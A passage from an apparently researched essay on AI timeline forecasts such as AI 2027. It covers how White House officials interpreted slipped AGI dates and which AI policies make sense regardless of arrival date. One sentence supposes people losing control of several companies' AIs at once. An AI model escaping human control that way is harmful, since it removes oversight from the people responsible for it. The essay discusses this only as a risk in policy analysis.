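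The team admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. The scenario's first footnote, which Mowshowitz's post on titotal's critique reproduces, had always said that the authors' medians were somewhat later than the dates in the story, but most readers would have seen the headline first.

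MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published within a week of the scenario, predicted that people would look back and call it too fast, and wished that the authors had warned of this more visibly. A story about the most likely course of events leaves out every delay that is individually unlikely. If there are ten possible delays, each with an independent 10% chance, the story includes none of them, yet there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen. The story can therefore be too fast even if its author judged every step correctly.

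Anyone who relaxed in January soon had reason to reconsider, because by April the AI Futures Project had moved its dates earlier again, and in November it moved them much earlier.

### Officials who thought the forecasts had failed

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Fortune (2025), he meant the idea that one leading AI would suddenly take off to AGI. As evidence, he said that five American companies were competing vigorously and that nobody had a monopoly, though he accepted that this could change (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

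Sacks wrote months before the newspapers reported Kokotajlo's later date, so he wasn't reacting to it. AI 2027 hadn't failed by then either, since its AIs don't automate coding until early 2027. Close competition is evidence against stories where one company gets far ahead. It is much weaker evidence against losing control of AI, because people could lose control of several companies' AIs at once, as in Christiano's more gradual route to catastrophe.

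Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, which quotes him, objects that people who say this have often ruled out only a narrow range of dates, but then make policy as if AGI were decades away. Moving a median forecast later doesn't rule out earlier dates. Early in 2026, after the press had reported a delay in his forecast, Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 28% chance of arriving during the current presidential term and a 35% chance during the next one.

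Krishnan is the closest example of an official dismissing the risk because a forecast date slipped. Marcus writes that Krishnan noted Kokotajlo's later date and was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". But this is Marcus's account, and Krishnan may have rejected imminent AGI for other reasons before he heard about the delay. *GPT-5*, a commentary on that model's botched release, also raises the reasonable concern that disappointment would give Washington a false impression of AI progress and lead to poor decisions, but this effect has not been documented.

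Marcus goes further and claims that the United States has built its "entire national policy" around the idea that AGI is imminent, and that, as far as he can tell, the White House takes its cues from podcasts that were enthusiastic about AI 2027. The timing doesn't support giving the scenario that much credit. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, after President Trump had revoked Biden's safety-testing rules on his first day back in office in January and Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris in February. Marcus may be right that a general belief in imminent AGI encouraged the race with China, but Krishnan and Sacks were arguing against that belief.

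According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials changed their minds because of an AI model, Anthropic's Mythos. By spring 2026 it had become so good at exploiting software flaws that the government considered it a threat to national security. The White House began discussing a formal review of new models before release, an idea its own officials had mocked, and opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use Mythos. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Like the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, these officials seem to have found a demonstration more persuasive than any scenario or forecast.

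### Policies that don't depend on a date

Misreading a forecast may matter little if officials choose policies that make sense across a wide range of AGI arrival dates. Suppose a program to test AI models costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 10 if AGI arrives within 15 years. It is worth funding if the chance of AGI arriving by then is above 10%. Even in 2021, when Lifland's median was 2060, he gave transformative AI slightly more than a 10% chance of arriving within 15 years. He and Kokotajlo have expected it sooner in every forecast since, so the program would have been worth funding each time.

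By contrast, the case for an emergency measure can depend on when AGI is expected. Suppose taking over the AI companies causes a loss of 4 units, and prevents a loss of 10 only if AGI arrives within three years. The takeover is then worthwhile if the chance of AGI arriving in that time is above 40%. A government that followed Kokotajlo's forecasts would have found it worthwhile in April 2025, when he put that chance close to 50%, but not in early 2026, when he put it at 28%. By November 2026 the AI 2027 team's forecasts would probably have justified the measure again.

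An article in Lawfare on Aschenbrenner's forecasts makes a similar distinction. If AGI is three years away, governments might need to nationalize companies, keep foreign researchers out or ban some large models. If it isn't, those measures could stifle the research and cooperation that would make AI safer. The article concludes only that governments have more time to prepare if AGI is further off, not that they can ignore the danger.

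Much of what witnesses and members have proposed in Congress would, like the testing program, still make sense if AGI took longer to arrive. CSET quoted the company heads' dates to argue that the government should protect AI companies' trade secrets and monitor what they are building, but both would still be sensible if AGI arrived in 2040. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal combines a policy of this kind with one that depends on the date. Axios reports that it would make AI companies more transparent and slow their research so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. If superintelligence wasn't going to arrive until 2045 anyway, slowing research would gain nothing, but transparency would still be useful.

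This is a good defense of particular policies, but the confusion still matters when officials decide how urgent AI is compared with everything else. A testing program that makes sense on any timeline won't get funded if budget officials think a failed prediction has discredited everyone who recommends it. Attention can also go to the wrong problems. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to "sit on their hands" while existing AI harms people.

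Governments could avoid relying on dates by tying rules to what AI can do, for instance by requiring a review of any model that can break into well-defended computers. Nobody would have to agree on a forecast, and a missed date wouldn't discredit the rules. But officials started discussing a review only after Mythos existed and about 50 companies were using it. Such a rule has to be in place before the AI that triggers it exists, so someone still has to estimate how soon that AI might arrive.
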